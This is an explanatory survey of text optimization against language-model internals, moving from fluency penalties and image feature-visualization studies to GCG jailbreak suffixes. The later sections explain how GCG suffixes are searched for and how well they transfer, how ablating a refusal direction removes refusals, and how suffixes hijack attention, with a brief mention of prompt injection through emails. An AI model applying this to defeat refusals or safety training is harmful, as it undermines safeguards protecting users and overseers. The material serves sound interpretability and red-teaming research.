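# What fluency constraints reveal when text is optimized against a language model's internal quantities

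## Optimizing text against a quantity inside a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Large models do this using billions of learned numbers, and each prediction passes through many thousands of intermediate values that nobody designed or labeled. One way to find out what such a value represents is to search for the text that drives it highest and then read that text. The method comes from research on image models, where it is called feature visualization. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) call the text version "dreaming" in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*. The same kind of search produces attack prompts when it targets a model's output instead of its intermediate values.

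Without a fluency constraint, the search usually returns gibberish. Many researchers therefore add a second term to the objective to reward text that has high probability under a language model. The results then look more like language, but they may not reveal more about the model.

### What a search can target

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. A frequent word like "the" is usually one token, while a rarer one like "unhappily" may take three. A model's vocabulary commonly has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

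At each layer, the model computes lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Pythia-12B, an open model with about 12 billion parameters, the list that passes from one layer to the next has 5,120 entries per token. Each layer also computes other lists internally, and a neuron is a unit that produces one entry in one of them. For instance, Thompson and colleagues found that neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B takes high values on "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo".

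A direction is a more general target than a neuron. Suppose an activation list has only three entries and some text produces (2, 0, 1). The projection of the text onto the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If a researcher has reason to think the direction stands for politeness, 2.0 is the text's politeness score. A single entry of the list is the special case in which the direction is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Neither kind of target is guaranteed to mean anything to a person. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that random directions in an image model often seemed interpretable, though less often than single neurons did. They also showed a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

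Mixed neurons of that sort led researchers to sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activation list out of a large stock of directions, under a penalty that keeps most of the stock at zero for any one input. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, write the reconstruction as

x̂ = W_dec · f(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

where x is the activation list. The inner part computes one number per feature and leaves most of them at zero; W_dec then adds up the directions of the few that remain. Each of those numbers is the activation of one SAE feature. A public set of SAEs for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B offers 16,384 features at each layer. One of them fires in passages about the Marvel films, and another on words such as "bit" and "little". Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, which makes SAE features more attractive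 targets than neurons.

Researchers usually interpret any of these targets without optimization. They run the model over a large corpus, record the target's value throughout, and read the passages where it was highest, called the maximally activating examples. For the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, and kept the top 64 passages. One scan can cover thousands of features, whereas optimization has to be run separately for each. But a scan finds only what the corpus contains, and it cannot separate things that occur together there. If every top passage for a feature is about wine and in French, the passages alone don't show whether the feature tracks wine or French. Optimization can produce new text, so it can try one without the other.

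### The objective and its penalty

In its plain form the problem is to find

t* = argmax f(t)

where t is a text, usually of fixed length, and f(t) is the target quantity: a neuron's activation, a projection, an SAE feature's activation, or the probability that the model's next word is "dog".

To optimize an image, a computer can change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises f. Tokens can't be changed slightly, because no token lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Text searches therefore replace whole tokens. The best-known of these searches, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients only to shortlist replacements to try.

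The penalized form subtracts a charge for unlikely text:

t*(λ) = argmax [ f(t) − λ · H(t) ]

H(t) is the cross-entropy of t, the average surprise per token under a language model:

H(t) = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The weight λ sets how much activation a text must gain to offset each additional unit of cross-entropy. For example, if one candidate text reaches an activation of 9 with a cross-entropy of 8, and another reaches 7 with a cross-entropy of 4, the first scores higher at λ = 0 (9 to 7), they tie at λ = 0.5 (5 each), and the second scores higher at λ = 1 (3 to 1). No single λ suits every target, because activations come on different scales and some targets lose less activation than others when the text becomes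 fluent. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the method of Thompson and colleagues, therefore keeps a separate best prompt for each of several weights.

Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain it in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* using a language of three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text, which corresponds to three equally likely options at each step. Its cross-entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. It gives the whole text "red red red red blue" a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.041. Its perplexity on that text is 1.89, and its cross-entropy is 0.64 nats.

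So the same five words have two scores, depending on which model scores them. The gap can be large with real text too. On one set of newspaper articles, Jurafsky and Martin obtained a perplexity of 962 from a model that ignored context, 170 from one that used the preceding word, and 109 from one that used the preceding two. Whether a prompt counts as fluent therefore depends on the model used to measure it, and scores from two models are comparable only if both use the same vocabulary.

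Length also affects perplexity, because the first few tokens of a passage have little context to make them predictable. Thompson and colleagues report that 12-token passages from the Pile average 3.7 nats per token under Pythia-12B (a perplexity of about 40), with a standard deviation of 1.1. A passage one standard deviation above that average, at 4.8 nats, has a perplexity of 121, which is unremarkable for twelve tokens but would be very high for a long document.

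### Why a free search lands on gibberish

Thompson and colleagues' explanation is that fluent text occupies a small part of the space of possible prompts, and nothing keeps a search that optimizes only for activation within that part.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹² strings of 12 tokens, or about 2 × 10⁵⁶. A string with the average cross-entropy of 3.7 nats per token has a total of 12 × 3.7 = 44.4 nats, so the language model assigns it a probability of e^(−44.4), about one in 2 × 10¹⁹. Because probabilities cannot add up to more than one, at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ strings can be at least this probable. If we take that as the number of typical passages, about one string in 10³⁷ is typical text. Perplexity gives the same result, since roughly 40 of the 50,000 tokens are plausible at each position, which is one in 1,250, or about one in 10³⁷ over twelve positions.

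This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the exponent depends on the cut-off. Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 nats as reasonably within the range of real text. Under that looser cut-off, there could be up to 10³¹ acceptable strings, which is still only one in 10²⁵.

Counting strings does not show which ones produce high activations, because a target that responds to a concept might favour real sentences about it. But that preference would have to be enormous to outweigh the difference in numbers. If typical text were a million times more likely than a random string to reach some high activation, the gibberish strings that reached it would still outnumber the typical ones by about 10³¹ to one. Gibberish also dominates among single-token edits. A 12-token sentence has about 600,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token, and only around 500 of them would read smoothly.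 A search that always takes the swap that raises f the most will leave ordinary language within a few steps unless something constrains it. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes, from prompt searches that other researchers published from 2019 onwards, that effective prompts are far more numerous and far less readable than the ones a person would write.

### Fluent, readable, interpretable

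A text is fluent if a language model gives it a low cross-entropy, readable if a person can make sense of it as language, and interpretable if a person can tell from it what the target responds to. Fluency depends on the text and the measuring model, and readability on the text and the reader, while interpretability also depends on the target. Papers on the subject often use these terms interchangeably, but much of the disagreement about fluency penalties depends on the differences between them.

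Imagine an SAE feature that responds to chess. Each of the following invented texts has one of the properties and lacks the other two.

| Invented text | Fluent | Readable | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| the the the the the the the the the the | yes | no | no |
| Grandmother ironed her walrus before the eclipse. | no | yes | no |
| rook}} Schach ;;bishop castl pawn//checkm | no | no | yes |

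The first scores well because a language model soon predicts the repetition. The second is a clear English sentence, but nearly every noun in it is improbable. The third is a jumble of fragments, but anyone who knows the game can see what they have in common.

Measured fluency tracks readability over much of its range. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) asked five people to rate the naturalness of 80 sentences, some written by GPT-4o and the rest by search methods that apply a fluency penalty. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, which is good evidence that the measure can separate natural sentences from garbled ones. It is unreliable when cross-entropy is very low, which Graham and colleagues note often means the text is merely repetitive. They excluded outputs below 3 nats as well as those above 9, and they add that the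 measure favours generic sentences.

No such correlation connects either property with interpretability, so interpretability needs its own test. Cardoso and colleagues rated it on a five-point scale, from no discernible pattern to an obvious pattern that matches the target's maximally activating examples. Grammar doesn't affect the rating, so the chess fragments could get the highest score, while a fluent sentence about a woman who closes a door and walks to her car would get the lowest if it activated the chess feature.

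Fluent text can also mislead readers about what a feature responds to. Fluent text optimized to activate an unknown feature might read like a news report on a chess tournament in Reykjavik. A reader would probably guess that the feature responds to chess, but it could equally respond to Iceland, sports results or news agency datelines. A plausible report of this kind would include all of these, whichever one activates the feature.

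### Two opposing expectations

There are reasonable arguments both for and against expecting readable optima to reveal more about a model's concepts than unreadable ones, and Olah and colleagues gave both in their 2017 discussion of images.

They found that without constraints, optimized images fill up with noise and fine repetitive patterns that excite a neuron strongly but do not occur in real life. A researcher has to get past these to learn how a model works in real life. The same argument for text is that training on ordinary language shaped the model's features, so they work normally on ordinary language. Graham and colleagues take this side. They assume, as a premise rather than a result of their work, that fluent inputs are more likely to turn up in actual use, represent more general patterns and reveal more of the underlying mechanism.

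The argument has a plausible mechanism. Models seem to represent more features than their activation lists have entries, so the features' directions have to overlap. Suppose the chess direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of thirty unrelated directions. A string of fragments that activates all thirty at strength 1 adds 3 to the chess projection without containing anything about chess. Ordinary sentences rarely combine thirty unrelated subjects, so a fluency penalty should prevent this. How much that matters is less clear, because Cardoso and colleagues expect interference chiefly among prompts with lower activations. If they are right, a search that reaches very high values may have found the real pattern whether or not its text is fluent.

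The contrary expectation rests on the fact that the penalty λ · H(t) does not contain f. The penalty would be the same if the chess feature were replaced with a feature for wine or with a random direction. It reflects only language in general, and so acts as a prior probability over texts. Olah and colleagues saw the same problem in image searches that used a learned model of realistic pictures. These searches gave the most lifelike results, but it could be unclear what came from the model under study and what came from the prior. They placed all such methods on a spectrum from free optimization, which avoids misleading correlations but has little connection with real use, to dataset examples, which are realistic but bring those correlations back. Raising λ moves a text search along that spectrum toward dataset examples. In a 12-token prompt where two tokens produce the activation, the other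 ten may be there only to make the sentence fluent, and the reader cannot tell which ten they are.

The fluency penalty takes no account of the target, but it can still help if the strings it removes are mostly ones that raise f in unusual ways. It does harm if it removes the clearest evidence, such as a bare list of chess terms, in favour of a weaker sentence with more incidental detail. Which of these happens has to be tested and may differ between targets. The test has to measure whether people can say what the target responds to, since comparing how the prompts read would favour the penalty by design. It also has to account for activation strength. A penalized search normally gives up some activation for fluency, so a fluent prompt may appear less informative than an unreadable one simply because it activates the target less.

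## Synthetic and natural images as explanations of image-model units

Image-model researchers were the first to run such tests with people. Participants looked at images that strongly activate a unit of a network, then predicted how the unit would respond to new images. A unit in these studies is usually a channel, which applies the same learned filter at every position of the picture, and its activation is the average over all positions. Most of the experiments used Inception V1, a small image classifier from the mid-2010s trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

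### How feature visualization makes an image

A feature visualization begins as random noise. Gradient ascent then changes the image in steps, each of which shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the unit's activation. The pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps.

Olah and colleagues did not fully understand why an unconstrained search fills the image with static, but they traced part of the problem to the network's architecture. Many layers shrink the image by moving a filter across it several pixels at a time, or by merging each small block of values into one. Some pixels then influence the result more than their neighbours, so the gradient has a checkerboard pattern, and each step of the search adds some of that pattern to the image. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which optimizes images towards directions for concepts such as "boat" and "cat", reports the same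 artifacts and still relies on the 2017 remedies.

Those remedies fall into three families:

- Frequency penalties charge for large differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They remove static, but also sharp edges that the unit may really respond to.
- Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive this treatment build up. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.
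- Learned priors keep the image realistic with a second model trained on real pictures, much as the fluency penalty does for text.

Olah and colleagues also had the search adjust the strengths of the broad and narrow waves that add up to the picture, instead of single pixels. They scaled the waves so that the narrow ones do not dominate. Fine patterns can still form, but only if the gradient consistently points toward them. Their published images, which the first experiments tested, combine this change with the random transformations.

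### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, set out to measure how much synthetic images help, and included natural ones only as a baseline. In each trial of their main experiment, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant had to say which of two new photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's activation range, activated the unit strongly.

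Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones. They also answered almost four seconds faster with natural references and were more often confident. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic references and 91% with natural ones. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for natural ones. Experts did no better than lay people, and the units that Olah and colleagues had identified as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

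One could object that photographs will naturally be better clues when the question is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural inputs, and that advocates of synthetic images had promised more precise explanations of exactly that. The reply is fair with respect to usefulness, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap comes from the synthetic images' content and how much from their strange look, which several participants found exhausting.

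The result has held up on other networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the test on nine models and 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses. Natural images helped more than synthetic ones in every model where they compared the two. For two of the models, they also made the task slightly harder by drawing the photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy then fell almost to chance with synthetic references and dropped sharply with natural ones, so people learned little from either kind about a unit beyond its most extreme responses.

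One of the nine models was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. Its synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but still far less helpful than photographs. The search method was the same for both networks, so part of the difficulty must come from the network itself. When fewer meaningless patterns activate a unit, the search has fewer to avoid.

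### Testing for causes

Olah and colleagues saw optimization's main advantage as its ability to separate what causes an activation from what usually appears with it, such as a dog's eyes from its face. The photograph test does not measure this ability.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim with a prediction task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. In one copy they placed a square patch where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more, which should be easy for anyone who knows what causes the activation.

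The 323 crowd workers each saw one type of reference or none. Those who saw synthetic images answered correctly 67% of the time. Accuracy was 66% or 67% with natural images, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the decisive spot. Workers without references still got 60% right, and always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible would score about 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd.

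Natural images helped more than synthetic ones in the earlier experiment, but neither type had an advantage here. This experiment is weaker evidence, because only seven points separate the best condition from no help at all, which leaves little room for differences between types of reference. It also tests whether participants can locate the cause more than whether they can identify it. If a unit responds to the texture of fur and a participant wrongly believes that it responds to the shape of a dog's head, the participant still picks the right copy, because both lie under the same patch. A sharper test would vary one property and hold the other fixed, for example by showing fur without a dog.

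### Whether synthetic images take the usual path

Prediction tests don't examine the network's internal processing, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did so in *Don't trust your eyes*. If a synthetic "cat" shows what the network detects in cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the layers as photographs of cats do.

They used units in the last layer of Inception V1, where each unit stands for one known class. For every layer, they computed the rank correlation ρ between the activations that two images produce, and placed the result on a scale:

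score = (ρ_synthetic − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different)

Here ρ_same is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, ρ_different between photographs of different classes, and ρ_synthetic between a photograph and a synthetic image of its class. As an invented example, if two cat photographs correlate at 0.50, a cat photograph and an airplane photograph at 0.30, and a cat photograph and a synthetic cat image at 0.32, the score is 0.1.

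The scores were close to zero through the first two thirds of the layers, where the synthetic cat resembled real cats about as little as a photograph of a pizza would. Similarity rose only in the last third, nearer the unit the search had maximized. Some mismatch in the earliest layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in color and grain. But the mismatch extended into middle layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects.

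Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately make a unit's synthetic visualizations unrelated to how it responds to natural images. They added a small circuit that detects synthetic images with over 99% accuracy and switches to a different unit's behaviour when it detects one. The visualizations then showed whatever the researchers chose, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on photographs fell by less than half a percentage point. This manipulation requires control over the model, so it is a concern for auditors but doesn't describe ordinary networks.

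The theoretical argument by Geirhos and colleagues is more general. Suppose a person knows a function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them, and uses some rule to predict its other values. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks as a class, there is always another function with the same extremes on which the rule does no better than always guessing the midpoint. The person can't even be guaranteed to tell whether a new input's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This worst-case result isn't specific to synthetic images, because a list of top photographs constrains an arbitrary function just as little. People scored 82% with synthetic references, so trained networks are evidently more predictable than the theorem's worst case.

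With text as with images, a search can raise any target to a record value through computations that ordinary inputs never use, and one cannot tell this from the value alone. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Their check could be applied to text by comparing the activations of an optimized prompt with those of natural passages in the layers before the target. A later section discusses evidence that models process machine-made prompts separately. Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be right.

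### Keeping the search close to real images

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) produced optimized images that passed the path check, which ordinary visualizations again failed. It starts the search from a photograph instead of noise and subtracts a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving the activations of an early layer away from those of the photograph. On average, the accentuated images correlated more strongly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with one another. These results depended on a moderate λ. Without the penalty, the images drifted back towards ordinary visualizations, and when λ was too large, they hardly differed from the starting photograph.

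*Feature Accentuation* then tested people on photographs that activated a unit for reasons its top examples did not illustrate well. Accuracy was 58.4% with accentuated images, 55.9% with top photographs and 50.3% with neither. The paper reports the 2.5-point advantage over photographs as statistically significant (p = 0.021), but it is small compared with standard errors of about five points. The method can also mislead. Maximizing the "school bus" unit from a photograph of an iguana adds school-bus features to the picture, and a viewer might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. To prevent this, *Feature Accentuation* adds a map of the regions that mattered in the original photograph.

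Other improvements change the regularizer. MACO fixes how much each wave contributes to the picture at values typical of photographs, and lets the search change only how the waves line up. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that, across three networks, people did better on the patch-covering task with MACO images than with the 2017 kind. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until the activations it causes in several layers have the same distribution as those from real reference images, instead of maximizing a unit's activation. In a test with 42 people, modelled on the earlier patch-covering study, participants answered 95% correctly with VITAL's images of inner units, against 89% with MACO's and 87% with the 2017 method's.

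That ranking suggests that images closer to photographs explain more, at least about responses to photographs. The VITAL study had no natural-image condition, so it doesn't show how synthetic images compare with natural examples. VITAL's references for an inner unit are also the photographic patches that activate it most, so its images can pick up incidental features that those patches share. Görgün and colleagues counter this by weighting each activation by its contribution to the target unit, which removes features such as the grass behind an animal.

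Recent work has moved on to SAE features, where synthetic and natural images sometimes agree. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), optimized images for one feature of an image generator clearly showed a human figure, and so did the feature's top dataset examples. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) combines the two sources by showing top photographs next to reconstructions of the same photographs with the feature turned up or down. It then asks an AI judge which of two new images activates the feature more. The paired versions differ only through the feature, the kind of isolation Olah and colleagues wanted from optimization.

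### What carries over to text

The image experiments compare regularized synthetic images with natural ones. The direct equivalent for text would compare fluent optimized prompts with the corpus passages that activate a unit most. The closest image evidence on how fluent prompts compare with gibberish is the advantage of MACO and VITAL over the 2017 method, but all three methods are regularized.

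The mathematics carries over more directly. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask which collection of images reaches a required average activation while staying as close as possible to natural images. The answer is the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where p is the probability of a natural image, s the activation, β the weight on activation, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For a text of n tokens, ln p(t) = −n · H(t). The most probable text under q is therefore the one that maximizes f(t) − (n/β) · H(t), which is the fluency-penalized objective with λ = n/β.

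A penalized search thus returns the peak of this distribution, and Zhou and colleagues object that a peak can be unrepresentative. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet hardly any real sequence looks like that. The repetitive texts that Graham and colleagues found at very low cross-entropy are probably another example. Several texts sampled from q would represent a feature better than one optimum.

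Other findings about images do not apply to text, which has no pixels or checkerboard gradients. Optimizing text produces gibberish mainly because gibberish strings far outnumber fluent ones. A fluent prompt also consists of familiar words, so readers should have less trouble with it than Borowski's participants had with synthetic images.

The two-choice test works well with text. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people read a description of an SAE feature and then chose between a passage that activated it and one on a similar subject that did not. They averaged 43.67 correct out of 50 with the best method's descriptions and 31.67 with a rival method's. The explanations were written descriptions, not optimized prompts, so the result does not show which kind of example text is better. But this is a harder test of causes than the photograph task, because a reader who has noticed only the subject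 of a feature's top passages cannot tell the right passage from a wrong one on a similar subject.

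## GCG suffixes: unreadable text and its effect inside the model

Much of the research on optimized text concerns attack prompts, such as jailbreaks, which make a chat model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, a method for finding jailbreaks automatically. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix, usually 20 tokens long, which it optimizes without a fluency penalty.

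GCG suffixes rarely make sense to a reader. Several groups have measured how they affect a model's activations, so GCG is a good case for asking whether people can still learn about a model from optimized text they can't read.

### One step of the search

The target quantity is the probability that the model's reply opens with a chosen phrase, one that agrees to the request and restates it. A model that starts this way will usually go on to comply. Zou and colleagues did not target the word "Sure" alone, because a suffix could make that word likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. The search minimizes the loss

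L(x) = −ln p(y* | x)

where x is the whole prompt and y* is the chosen opening. This loss measures how surprising the reply is. The fluency penalty H(t) would measure how surprising the prompt is, and GCG never computes it.

To get a gradient for text, GCG uses the form in which tokens enter the model. Each token is a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. If the vocabulary were "cat", "dog", "tree" and "blue", "dog" would be (0, 1, 0, 0). The model multiplies this vector by a table of learned numbers, and all the later steps are also differentiable. Calculus therefore gives a gradient g with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Swapping the current token u for another token v removes one unit of u and adds one unit of v, so

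L(after) ≈ L(before) + g_v − g_u

The estimate is noisy for a change as large as a whole token. One step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at every position of the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative entries. Zou and colleagues kept 256.
3. Draw a batch of candidates at random, 512 in their experiments. Each is the current suffix with one token replaced from the shortlist for its position.
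4. Run the model on every candidate to get its exact loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The search ran for 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has a million possible single-token swaps. The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, and each step tests about a tenth of them.

For an invented, harmless example, suppose the request is "Name a colour" and the target reply is "Teal". The suffix currently reads "lamp river seven", and the model gives "Teal" a probability of 0.02, which is a loss of 3.91. With two shortlisted tokens per position and a batch of three, a step might look like this:

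| Swap | Estimated change in loss | In the batch | Probability of "Teal" | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp → duck | −1.5 | yes | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| lamp → paint | −0.9 | no | | |
| river → }} | −1.3 | yes | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| river → ocean | −1.1 | no | | |
| seven → green | −0.8 | yes | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| seven → Ltd | −0.6 | no | | |

The new suffix is "lamp }} seven". "Duck" had a good gradient score but helped very little. "Ocean" might have helped more than "}}", but the random sample didn't include it.

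GCG's random draw covers all positions at once, while AutoPrompt, an earlier method, picks a single position before each step and tests replacements only there. This difference had a large effect when the task was to make the small open model Vicuna-7B output an exact string. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88%.

### Why the result is seldom readable

None of the five steps takes readability into account, which corresponds to λ = 0 in the penalized objective from the first section. Most single-token changes to any text make it unreadable. Changing one token at a time also makes it harder to move from one readable phrase to another. To get from "in the kitchen" to "on a boat", the search would have to pass through half-changed phrases, each of which would have to score better than hundreds of other candidates on the target alone. The next section reports the perplexity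 of the resulting suffixes.

A suffix can still contain meaningful language where that language happens to raise the target quantity. Zou and colleagues show a fragment of one suffix with an instruction to restate the first sentence and put "Sure" in, which is close to a literal description of their objective. They add that many suffixes are less structured, but their impression was that suffixes optimized on several requests and models at once are more likely to have some structure.

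The suffixes in *TRAP* (2024) have a harmless target. Each makes a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model answer with one particular number, such as 162. They mix pieces of program code and mathematical typesetting with words from several languages. Some include "digits" or "percentage", so a reader might guess that numbers are involved, but not which number a suffix produces.

### Success rates in 2023 and since

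In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes optimized for one request at a time succeeded on 99% of requests with Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2. When they optimized a single suffix on 25 requests together and tried it on 100 new ones, it succeeded on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

Some suffixes also worked on commercial models that were not used in the search. Across 388 requests, at least one of a handful of suffixes succeeded 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that the rate was high for GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

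Later results are lower, partly because the grading is stricter. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) finds that checking replies for stock refusal phrases greatly overstates success compared with having GPT-4o judge them. It also finds larger models harder to attack than smaller ones. Size can't be the only factor, because ordinary GCG suffixes also rarely worked on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. They succeeded in only 1.4% of 40,000 pairings of a suffix with a request in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025).

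*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested GCG on a different task, in which the attacker hides an instruction in an email or document that an AI agent will read. GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 45.2% for a method in which a language model writes and revises coherent attacks. Text optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. GCG in its original form is therefore no longer a strong attack on leading models. The studies of its internal effects need access to a model's weights, and they used open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

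### The refusal direction

To see what a suffix changes, researchers first needed a measure of refusal inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

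They took these averages at the chat-template tokens, the fixed tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Each combination of layer and token gives one candidate for r. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing the model's other behaviour little.

Their first test removed the direction. If r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, the operation on an activation list x is

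x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In the three-entry example from the first section, the activations (2, 0, 1) had a projection of 2.0 onto the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting 2.0 times the direction leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6), whose projection is zero. The component of the activations perpendicular to the direction stays the same.

Removing the direction at every layer and token stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. For Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier labeled harmless fell from 97% to 15%. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

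These results show that the direction controls refusal, but they don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues caution that it could represent "harm" or "danger". The direction is also active on harmful requests in base models, which haven't been trained to refuse, so safety training seems to use a distinction the model had already learned.

### What a suffix does to the refusal direction

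Arditi and colleagues then examined one GCG suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They had generated 100 suffixes of 20 tokens and picked one that worked on a wide range of requests. They ran 128 harmful instructions through the model unchanged, then with this suffix, and then with a new random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes controlled for the effect of adding any gibberish.

At the last token before the reply, the model's activations on harmful instructions aligned strongly with the refusal direction. This alignment stayed high with random suffixes, but the GCG suffix reduced it across the layers to about the level measured on 128 harmless instructions.

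They traced the change to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head's attention weights over the tokens so far add up to one, so more attention to some tokens means less to others. The researchers picked the eight heads whose outputs contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. These heads normally attend to the instruction, but when the GCG suffix was added, they attended mainly to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply. Random suffixes did not have this effect.

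This part of their work rests on one suffix and one small model, and they chose the suffix because it worked unusually well. The larger study by Ball and colleagues makes the finding more convincing. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each pairing of a suffix with a request, they measured the "suffix push":

push = (projection without the suffix) − (projection with it)

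Both projections are onto the refusal direction, so a positive push means that the suffix moved the model away from refusal. In all four models, across 990,000 pairings each, a larger push predicted success on requests the suffix had not been optimized for. When push was the only predictor, an increase of one standard deviation went with odds of success about 3.6 times as high in Llama 3.2 and 35 times as high in Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the one the suffix was optimized for predicted little.

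### Attention at the last few tokens

A suppressed refusal direction could cause the jailbreak or merely be a sign that the model is about to comply. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested for causation by interfering with attention. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimized on a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest on 20% to 60%.

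They sampled 1,000 of the successful attacks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Cutting the suffix off from the chat-template tokens just before the reply made nearly all the attacks fail. Blocking the flow to the reply itself only occasionally made an attack fail.

The suffix must do more than make the model begin its reply with "Sure". When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the affirmative opening into the reply themselves and blocked the same connection again, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes.

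They also ran the test in reverse, with 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same instruction. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one and changed nothing else. In most pairs, the failed attack then succeeded. Most of the effect therefore passes through the few template tokens, although the suffix has 20 tokens and the reply may have hundreds.

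To measure how much of the activity at these tokens comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. At a given layer, the attention output at the last template token is a vector Y, the sum of contributions from all the tokens so far. If the suffix contributes Y_s, its dominance is

D = (Y_s · Y) / (Y · Y)

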